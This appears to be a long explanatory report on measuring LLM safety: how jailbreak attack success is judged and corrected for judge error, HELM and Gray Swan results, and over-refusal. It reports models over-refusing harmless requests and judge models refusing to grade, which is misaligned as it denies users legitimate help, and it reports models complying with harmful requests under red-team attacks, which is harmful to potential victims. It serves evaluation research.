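The benchmark has also grown since its first release. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that MLCommons added French in version 1.1, announced at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a family of benchmarks, with safety tests in English, French and Chinese and separate jailbreak tests for text and for text combined with images. It reports 59,624 prompts, 477 images and 109 models tested. The jailbreak test, which MLCommons lists as a draft version 0.5, keeps the same hazard categories and measures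 how much a model's safety deteriorates under attack.

The name "AILuminate" therefore no longer identifies a single fixed test. A score has to be reported with the version, language and type of test, and a grade also has to be reported with the reference score. MLCommons can also change the hidden official set by rotating in reserve prompts if it sees signs that models have overfitted to the old ones.

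## How answers are judged and turned into a score

Two research groups can get identical answers from the same model to the same prompts and still report different unsafe-output rates. They may disagree about which answers are unsafe, or their judges may make different mistakes.

Whether a model complied with a request and whether its answer could cause harm are separate questions, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. With a flat refusal, the answer to both is no. But if someone asks for fake news and the model writes an absurd joke with a note that the story is false, it has not refused, yet the joke would fool hardly anyone. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, in which a model agrees to explain how to make a bomb and then gives a recipe for sauce.

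Researchers define a harmful answer differently. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted any real attempt to comply as harmful, even if the resulting code would not run. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) judged answers by whether they would help the person asking. Wan and colleagues used a rule that depended on the type of request. For weapons or hacking, they counted steps towards the goal even if those steps would fail, but they counted fake news or an insult only if it could do some harm.

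### Four kinds of judge

Human raters can apply any of these criteria, and researchers usually test other judges against the raters' labels. But raters disagree a good deal, as Anthropic's reviewers did about its red-team conversations, and their labels are expensive. Souly and colleagues spent \$2,500 on labels for 1,361 answers. At that price, labelling one model's answers to a 12,000-prompt benchmark would cost about \$22,000.

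Refusal-phrase matching takes almost no compute. A program searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This method tests only for refusal, and not very well. The list that Wan and colleagues used has 37 phrases, including "never" and "is not", so a dangerous answer that contains either of these common phrases counts as a refusal.

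Trained classifiers are models tuned on labelled examples to output a verdict, and they differ in what they predict. Meta's Llama Guard 3 predicts whether a text is unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier predicts whether the answer is a clear instance of the behaviour requested. OpenAI's Moderation service scores the answer without the request and has no misinformation category.

The fourth kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. These range from one line asking for a harm rating between 1 and 5 to a detailed rubric. The StrongREJECT rubric combines three ratings:

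$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1. The judge rates the other two from 1 to 5, and a program rescales those ratings to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with no specific or convincing content.

Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with human ratings of answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching rated harm 0.48 too high on average, and OpenAI's Moderation service rated it 0.16 too low. The HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric were both about 0.01 too high. Phrase matching's ranking of the jailbreaks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). The researchers' explanation is that jailbreaks which get past safety training often make the model less capable, so many answers that are not refusals are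 useless.

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on two human-labelled sets. The best was JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of one set and 95% of the other, and it marked 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful. The same researchers built JADES and the first set, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as success, but JADES also did best on the second set. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. One of them was right on 85.5% of the second set, but about 35% of the attacks it marked as successful had failed.

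*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at recognising explicit material such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. This may be one reason AILuminate's raters check only whether specialized advice includes a disclaimer.

A judge may also fail to give a verdict. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared judges on 35,508 answers to Chinese prompts. No judge was best on every measure, and one returned no usable label for 625 answers, nearly 2%. If the model being tested gives unsafe answers 1% of the time, counting that many missing labels as unsafe rather than safe could more than double its reported rate.

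### Eight judges on the same answers

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to find out how researchers choose among these options. Of these papers, 66 report an attack success rate. Only five develop their own definition of harm, 23 take one from earlier work, 18 leave the definition to the judge model and 23 give none, with some overlap between these groups. To judge answers, 39 papers use classifiers, 35 use language-model judges, 14 use phrase matching and 13 use human annotation. Most of these papers therefore took their meaning of "success" from a dataset, classifier or prompt that someone else had made.

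Wan and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the 520 prompts of AdvBench against two older Meta models, Llama 2 (7B) and Llama 3 (8B). They used one attack that alters the prompt and another that alters the model. The first author labelled all 1,040 answers from the prompt-based attack and found 48 successes, 22 from Llama 2 and 26 from Llama 3. Eight judges from the reviewed papers then labelled the same answers. The last four rows of the table show judges that all use GPT-4o, each with different instructions.

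| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| Scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| Yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
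| Scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| Yes/no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, although the judges agreed on most of the answers. All eight rejected 918 answers, and all eight accepted another 10. They split on the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes, so they disagreed mainly on the answers that determine the score.

Llama 2 appears more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 when the HarmBench classifier judges the answers, but less than half as vulnerable when OpenAI Moderation does. The human labels show almost no difference between the two models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 answers that the annotator had labelled as successes, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the annotator had labelled as failures. The phrase list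 classified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

After a correction for multiple comparisons, the HarmBench gap is not statistically significant but the Moderation gap is. However, the Moderation gap came largely from a judge that repeatedly mistook refusals for harm, and a significance test accounts for chance, not for repeated errors of this kind.

The ASR also depends on the rating at which an attack counts as successful. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only ratings of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10, and its ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% across cutoffs because its ratings clustered at the two ends.

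Phrase matching performed fairly well in this experiment, though Souly and colleagues had found it the most biased of their judges. This is probably because the attack here was weak. Most answers were plain refusals, so the absence of a refusal was a fairly good sign that the attack had succeeded. The 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study produced many answers that did not refuse but had no useful content. A judge that works on one kind of answer may therefore fail on another.

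Large differences show up even with a poor judge. Under every judge, the attack that alters the model had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than the prompt-based one. When two models are both fairly safe, the small difference between them depends on the choice of judge.

The human labels are seriously limited because they come from one person, who applied a criterion written after a pilot round. That annotator could check whether code would work but sometimes could not tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as one reference point. The results show that judges differ, but they are weaker evidence about which judge is best.

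### How much raters differ

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) examined how much safety ratings depend on who gives them. They had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 answered questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a rating counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes". Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

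Trust-and-safety experts also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. Only the experts called the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. Replacing the crowd with the experts would therefore raise the unsafe-output rate by 26 points without any change in the chatbot. The experts aren't obviously right. They may be better at applying a company's policy because they write the rating guidelines, but the crowd may be closer to what users think.

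Agreement also varied among demographic groups, but which group agreed most depended on the statistic. Latino raters ranked highest on a standard measure of reliability, while white raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. These comparisons are rough because each ethnic group had only 13 to 25 raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a later study of image-generating models, divided the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.03 for Generation Z raters as a whole but 1.38 for Black Generation Z raters, so a panel balanced on age alone could miss a fairly consistent point of view.

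Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere disagreement among raters from disagreement caused by carelessness or badly written questions. A majority vote hides disagreement whatever its cause, so a conversation that 53 of 104 raters call unsafe adds as much to the score as one that all 104 call unsafe.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that both rates estimate the same kind of quantity. Nobody would compare two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another, but they found a similar mismatch in a well-known jailbreak study, which reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study scored the rival on one answer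 per prompt and its own method on the best of 392. If a prompt draws an unsafe answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%.$$

Changing only how unsafe answers are counted can raise the reported rate from 1% to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the unaltered prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and sampled 50 answers to each from an older Llama model. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer was judged unsafe. The earlier comparison had reported 88% for its best jailbreak, though with a different judge.

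The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that the rates measure what they are supposed to measure, which requires suitable prompts. The same set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts includes a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the set's ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might in seven, and clearly would not in two. A model that answers harmless prompts in the set gets a worse score without being any less safe.

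Even with good prompts and one counting rule, a comparison can fail because the judge makes different mistakes on different models.

### What judge errors do to the score

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of safe answers that it passes. If a model's true unsafe-output rate is $\theta$, the observed rate will on average be

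$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0).$$

The first term counts unsafe answers that the judge catches, and the second counts false alarms. For example, a judge might have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. These values are realistic, since Llama Guard 3 scores 94% and 98% on the labels from Wan and colleagues.

| True rate | Unsafe answers caught | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
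| 20% | 18.00% | 1.60% | 19.60% |
| 10% | 9.00% | 1.80% | 10.80% |
| 1% | 0.90% | 1.98% | 2.88% |
| 0.5% | 0.45% | 1.99% | 2.44% |

At a true rate of 20%, the two kinds of error nearly cancel. At 1%, more than two-thirds of the flagged answers are false alarms. The last model's true rate is half that of the model above it, but their observed rates differ by less than a fifth, and even a perfectly safe model would score 2%. A judge that was accurate enough for models from a few years ago can therefore be useless for today's safest ones, even if its error rates haven't changed.

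If the judge has the same error rates on both models, their expected scores stay in the correct order. The expected gap shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.44, and a tester still has to distinguish it from sampling error. But if the judge's specificity is 98.5% on the less safe model and 98% on the safer one, the less safe model scores 2.39% and the safer one 2.44%, so a half-point difference in specificity reverses the ranking.

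A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still give them different scores. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give unsafe answers half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of each system's answers. If the judge flags 76% of the unsafe answers and 16% of the safe ones from the first system, that system scores 46%. If it flags 90% and 30% from the second, that system scores 60%. The researchers also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

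Newer safety training could lead judges to mark more safe answers as unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared a language-model judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then gave harmless material on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous or how to prevent the harm. OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards somewhat similar answers, so a judge like this one could give a model a worse score for becoming more helpful.

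*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides the most pessimistic evidence on automated judges. The study covered 100 HarmBench requests, four open-weight models and five ways of presenting the requests. People labelled 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of one model's answers to direct requests and 58% of another's.

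These figures overstate how bad the judges are on a whole benchmark, because the sample leaves out every answer that the first judge passed, including the easy refusals. But they show that judges often misjudge flagged answers and that accuracy varies with the model. Adding more judges doesn't reliably help, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and still disagreed with the human labels.

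### Correcting for the errors

If a tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the error formula can be turned around to estimate the true rate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

An observed rate of 2.88% gives $(0.0288 - 0.02)/0.88 = 1\%$, which is the true rate. This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

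The tester has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. With $m_0$ safe answers and $m_1$ unsafe ones in that set, and $n$ answers in the benchmark, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

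For a safe model, $\theta$ is tiny, so the middle term dominates and the tester most needs to know the specificity. In this example, the rule Lee and colleagues derive for dividing the labelling work means labelling about 15 safe answers for every unsafe one.

Even then, the corrected rate can be imprecise. With 12,000 benchmark answers and a calibration set of 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe answers, a corrected unsafe rate of 1% has a 95% margin of about one percentage point, so the true rate could be anywhere from about zero to 2%. If people instead labelled a random 1,100 of the model's own answers and the tester used only those labels, the margin would be about 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge has its greatest advantage over human labels when the true rate is near 50%, far from the rates of the safest models.

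A less laborious approach is to have people read every answer the judge flags. In the example, that means 346 answers, of which about 238 are false alarms and 108 are unsafe. This gives a rate of 0.9%, and the only error left is the dozen or so unsafe answers the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a version of this correction, multiplying the ASR by the share of flagged answers that people confirm. The correction works only if the judge misses few unsafe answers. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of 48 successes in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, so a rate corrected this way would leave out nearly half of the unsafe answers.

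A formula cannot correct the measured defect rate when the judge misses every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with an AI agent that handled transactions, in which the judge flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. The judge's flag rate is then $p = 0$, so the corrected rate is zero or negative.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the benchmark, though Lee and colleagues show that the two sets may contain different shares of unsafe answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sensitivity and specificity can vary with the model being judged. On biology exam questions, one judge's $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. Sharing a calibration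 between two such models can produce a confident estimate that the worse model is better. Fiedler therefore recommends checking $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ separately for every model, which reduces the savings from automated judging.

### What a report should state

Readers first need to know the criterion for judging answers, including whether compliance alone counts as a failure. Wan and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the judge's instructions, model version and cutoff, to check the judge against a small labelled sample, and to consider reporting results under more than one judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend also reporting how well the judge performs on each model being compared. The report should also state how verdicts are counted, how many answers are used per prompt, and how missing verdicts are treated.

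Official guidance is similar but mainly covers capability tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and using the same criteria and graders for all models. It expressly excludes red-teaming and refusal tests.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) comes close to this standard. Its judge scored refusal and unsafe compliance as separate questions and came from a company whose models were not tested. A person who could not see the judge's verdicts labelled 185 of the answers and agreed closely with the judge on unsafe compliance (kappa 0.86).

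Testers should also keep every answer and every verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often could not repair a flawed comparison afterwards without detailed records. With a fixed test set, a tester who adopts a better judge in 2027 can also use it to rescore the saved answers of a model from 2024, even if the developer has withdrawn that model.

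## How often aligned models give unsafe answers on these tests

The best aligned models now refuse almost every direct harmful request. When attackers rework the request, the newest OpenAI and Google models still give unsafe answers on roughly 1% to 6% of attempts. Most models rarely refuse some expert virology questions.

### HELM Safety in 2024

In November 2024, public safety results were too patchy for comparing models. Kaiyom and colleagues looked for published results from 24 prominent models on five tests, and their table shows full results for only 17 of the 120 combinations. Their suite, HELM Safety, ran all of them. Only one of the five tests came from a crowd:

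| Test | Who wrote the items | Items listed | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team set | Crowdworkers | 38,961 | Attacks on Anthropic's early models |
| HarmBench | Researchers and language models | 321 | Harmful requests |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Researchers | 100 | Blunt requests touching severe harms |
| XSTest | Researchers | 450 | Harmless requests that look dangerous, mixed with unsafe ones |
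| BBQ | Researchers, using templates | 58,492 | Multiple-choice questions on social bias |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B judged the answers to the first four tests, and HELM averaged their ratings. Kaiyom and colleagues chose these two models partly because other candidates refused to grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave a usable rating for only 73% of one weak model's answers to HarmBench.

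Every HELM score is between 0 and 1, where higher is safer. According to Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, part of a site that publishes benchmark results item by item, the scores keep the judges' intermediate ratings. A score of 0.98 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 2% of answers were unsafe, because two entirely bad answers in a hundred would give the same score as four half-bad ones.

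Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first overall, with a mean score of 0.98 according to Stanford HAI. DBRX Instruct scored 0.63, the lowest of the 2024 models in Stanford HAI's chart. Even strong models of the time sometimes complied with obviously unsafe requests. GPT-4 Turbo and a Llama 3 model each refused 99 of the 100 SimpleSafetyTests prompts, but both wrote an email persuading strangers to send the user money.

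For nine models, Kaiyom and colleagues also compared plain HarmBench requests with versions that an automated method had altered to get past safety training:

| Model | Plain requests | Altered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.73 | 0.63 |
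| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The average score fell by about 19 points, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. Claude 3 Haiku lost 29 points and fell from second place to fourth, while GPT-4o mini lost only 8 and rose from fourth to second. Scores on plain requests predicted fairly well which models were weakest, but they were a poor guide to how well the better models would resist attacks.

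### The same tests in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, copied scores from the HELM leaderboard on 31 May 2026 for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026):

| Model | Anthropic red-team set | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | XSTest | BBQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
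| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

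The averages for Gemini and Mistral are not directly comparable, because Gemini's leaves out its BBQ score and Mistral's includes it. The reported gap is 0.20, but it would be about 0.07 if both averages left BBQ out and 0.03 if both included it. The BBQ scores are also unreliable. BBQ offers three answers to each question, so random guessing should score about 0.33. Gemini's 0.00 and Mistral's 0.14 probably mean that the models' answers were not in the format the scoring program expected.

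Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* explains that HELM sends each request directly, whereas the original benchmark wraps the requests in 16 attack methods. A score of 0.99 in the HarmBench column therefore shows only that a model declines plain requests, although the Future of Life Institute describes this test as a measure of jailbreak resistance.

The average also depends on which tests are included. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, from early 2026, reports an average safe rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro across its own selection of standard benchmarks. The same model scores 0.93 on HELM.

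An earlier copy of the leaderboard, in Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), makes it possible to compare successive models from five developers:

| Older and newer model | Anthropic red-team set | HarmBench, plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 → 0.94 | 0.65 → 0.87 |
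| Grok 4, Grok 4.3 | 0.96 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.47 → 0.68 |

On HarmBench, the developers whose earlier models scored lowest have improved a great deal. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.63 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.99 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's scores have not risen in the same way, since neither of its two newer models matches the 0.98 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in 2024. That comparison is rough, though, because the leaderboard now uses 400 HarmBench items and Kaiyom and colleagues listed 321.

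On the crowdworkers' attacks, four of the five newer models score lower than their predecessors. HELM uses 995 of these attacks, and with that many, a drop from 0.98 to 0.94 is too large to be chance. The lower scores may not mean the models became less safe. Opus and Sonnet are different product lines, and newer models more often give partial, careful answers, which judges can wrongly score as harmful. Gemini's scores fell on four of the five tests, including to zero on BBQ, so a technical fault may account for some of its decline.

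The change is much clearer over a longer period. In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. The eight models from 2026 score between 0.89 and 0.99 on a sample of the same attacks. The judges differ, and the newer models face replayed attacks instead of a live attacker, but the change is so large that better safety training almost certainly contributed to it.

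Stanford HAI's chart of mean scores shows a similar pattern. The lowest score rose from 0.63 among models released in 2024 to 0.84 among those released in 2025, while the highest was 0.98 in both years.

### Where models still answer

Models that score high on blunt requests can still refuse very few specialist ones. The Future of Life Institute also reports results from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which experts marked some questions as too hazardous to answer. Lower is better in the institute's table, so the figures appear to be the share of hazardous questions that each model did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 is at 42%, Grok 4.3 is at 44%, GPT-5.5 is at 84%, and the other five models in the HELM table are between 98% and 100%.

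GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 Max refuse everything on SimpleSafetyTests but very little on this test. An expert question about a laboratory procedure contains no threats or alarming words, and a legitimate researcher might ask it. An answer may also be wrong or useless, so failing to refuse is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

Developers' system cards, the documents they publish with new models, concentrate on how much a model's answers would help an attacker. In the cards that the Future of Life Institute reviewed, Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful, Meta did the same with Muse Spark, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability partly with a version that refuses less. These tests estimate what someone could get from a model after defeating its safety training, not how often the released product gives unsafe answers.

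The cards also differ in whether they report tests of the released version. Anthropic and OpenAI released the versions that went through the final round of these tests. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro afterwards and documented the changes. For DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, the institute found no mention of biological or chemical risk testing.

### Over-refusal

A model can get a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests by refusing every request. Any refusal rate therefore needs to be reported with a rate of over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful.

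Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* describes a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with unsafe lookalikes. Combining both kinds of prompt into one score hides which kind of mistake a model made. GLM 5.1 scores only 0.46 on XSTest, and someone would have to read its answers to tell what went wrong. Its score on AIR-Bench 2024, which counts appropriate refusals, is the highest of the eight models (0.94), which would fit over-refusal. But it also has the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt calls for caution and a model that simply refused too much would do well.

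All five developers' newer models also score lower on XSTest than their predecessors. Four dropped by one to five points, and Gemini fell from 0.99 to 0.75. If the lower scores reflect over-refusals, part of the improvement on HarmBench came from refusing more harmless requests. They could instead reflect unsafe answers, which would mean the newer models got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

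Newer tests measure unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals separately. Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* describes one set of harmless but sensitive prompts, which a model should answer, and another of toxic prompts, which it should refuse. Scale Labs, which maintains the FORTRESS benchmark on national security and public safety, notes that researchers often test over-refusal separately from resistance to jailbreaks. A developer could then report progress on one without showing how the other changed.

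The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, puts both into its main score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists five components covering 56 models: adapted versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, and the company's own adversarial test, which checks whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. For each type of harm, the index includes harmful requests and harmless counterparts. Let $R$ be the share of harmful requests refused and $C$ the share of harmless ones answered. The score is a weighted mean of the two, with more weight on refusals. As a simplified illustration, take

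$$S = wR + (1-w)C, \qquad w = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Very cautious | 95% | 60% | 83 |
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 90 |

If models were ranked only by refusals, the model that is useless to everyone would come first. The combined score reverses the order, but choosing the weight requires a judgment about how many frustrated users are worth one prevented harm. At $w = 0.9$, the very cautious model would score 91.5 and beat the balanced one.

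Artificial Analysis limits the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and chemical weapons, and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. This makes the labels easier to defend, but it also means the index measures refusals where developers have the least reason to disagree about them. NVIDIA and Reflection, which make models, were among the companies that helped with the accompanying list of risks.

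### Attacks from public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, collects attacks from people who compete to break the models. Its public contests have paid out more than \$1 million in prizes since September 2024, and entrants don't know which model they are attacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how well new models resist attacks collected this way. The company keeps the benchmark items private to keep them out of training data.

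Two of its benchmarks test whether jailbreaks can get help with chemical or biological weapons out of a model, in either one message or several. Gray Swan calls a success a "break", and it reports the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026 it published these rates:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
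| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are attack success rates per attempt, so they cannot be compared directly with HELM's scores, which mostly come from plain requests or very old attacks. They do separate the models well. Gemini 4 Neon's rate on chemical misuse is about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's, a much wider gap than any among the top three models on HELM. The rates do not measure over-refusal, so somebody choosing between these models would also want to know how many ordinary chemistry questions each one declines.

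### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. The calculation that turned a 1% rate into 98% over 392 tries works for any success rate $p$ and any number $k$ of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The expression $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ attempts fail. Applied to the chemical misuse rates, the formula gives:

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra (1.4%) | GPT-6.2 Sol (2.3%) | Gemini 4 Neon (5.7%) |
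|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 21% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 69% | 95% |
| 100 | 76% | 90% | 99.7% |

On this calculation, even the safest of the three would probably give an unsafe answer to someone who tried 50 times. But the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones are not, because some requests and some attacks are much more likely to work than others. Suppose that 98% of requests never succeed against a model and the other 2% succeed 70% of the time. The average is again 1.4% per attempt. But someone who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times succeeds about 2% of the time, compared with 76% if attempts were independent, because most requests never work however often they are repeated.

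If that person switched to a new random request after every failure, the formula would hold and the chance would be 76%. How much persistence helps therefore depends on whether the attacker repeats one idea or tries different ones.

In December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, tested how repeating a dangerous request affects whether models help with it. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Arena picked 735 dangerous requests about hacking, fraud and privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents, which could use software tools as well as write text. The models worked in a sandbox without internet access, and other models judged whether they had really helped.

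On average, the models complied in about 15% of single runs. They complied at least once in five runs on 28.8% of the requests. For the weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the figure rose from 44.2% to 68.3%, whereas independent runs would have given

$$1 - (1 - 0.442)^5 \approx 95\%.$$

The two MiniMax figures are consistent with a model that always refuses about 31% of the requests and complies with the rest about 64% of the time. The real pattern is surely less simple, but MiniMax evidently gave safe answers to many requests every time Arena repeated them.

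Success was similarly uneven among people in Gray Swan's competition. Its 4,508 entrants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of these succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Only 1,179 entrants, about 26%, had any, and they averaged 133 each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few tries, so skill cannot explain the whole difference. But the per-attempt rate still mostly reflects a few people, as it did in Anthropic's red team in 2022.

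The formula can also understate the risk, because attempts are not always independent. A person who studies each refusal and adjusts the next message may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The table above is best read as a warning that small rates add up, since the actual chance for any one attacker may be well above or below its figures.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

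Many companies put a filter in front of their model, usually a separate classifier that stops dangerous requests before the model receives them. The user gets no harmful answer whether the filter blocks the request or the model refuses it, so a test that doesn't record which one happened can't measure how well the model itself was trained.

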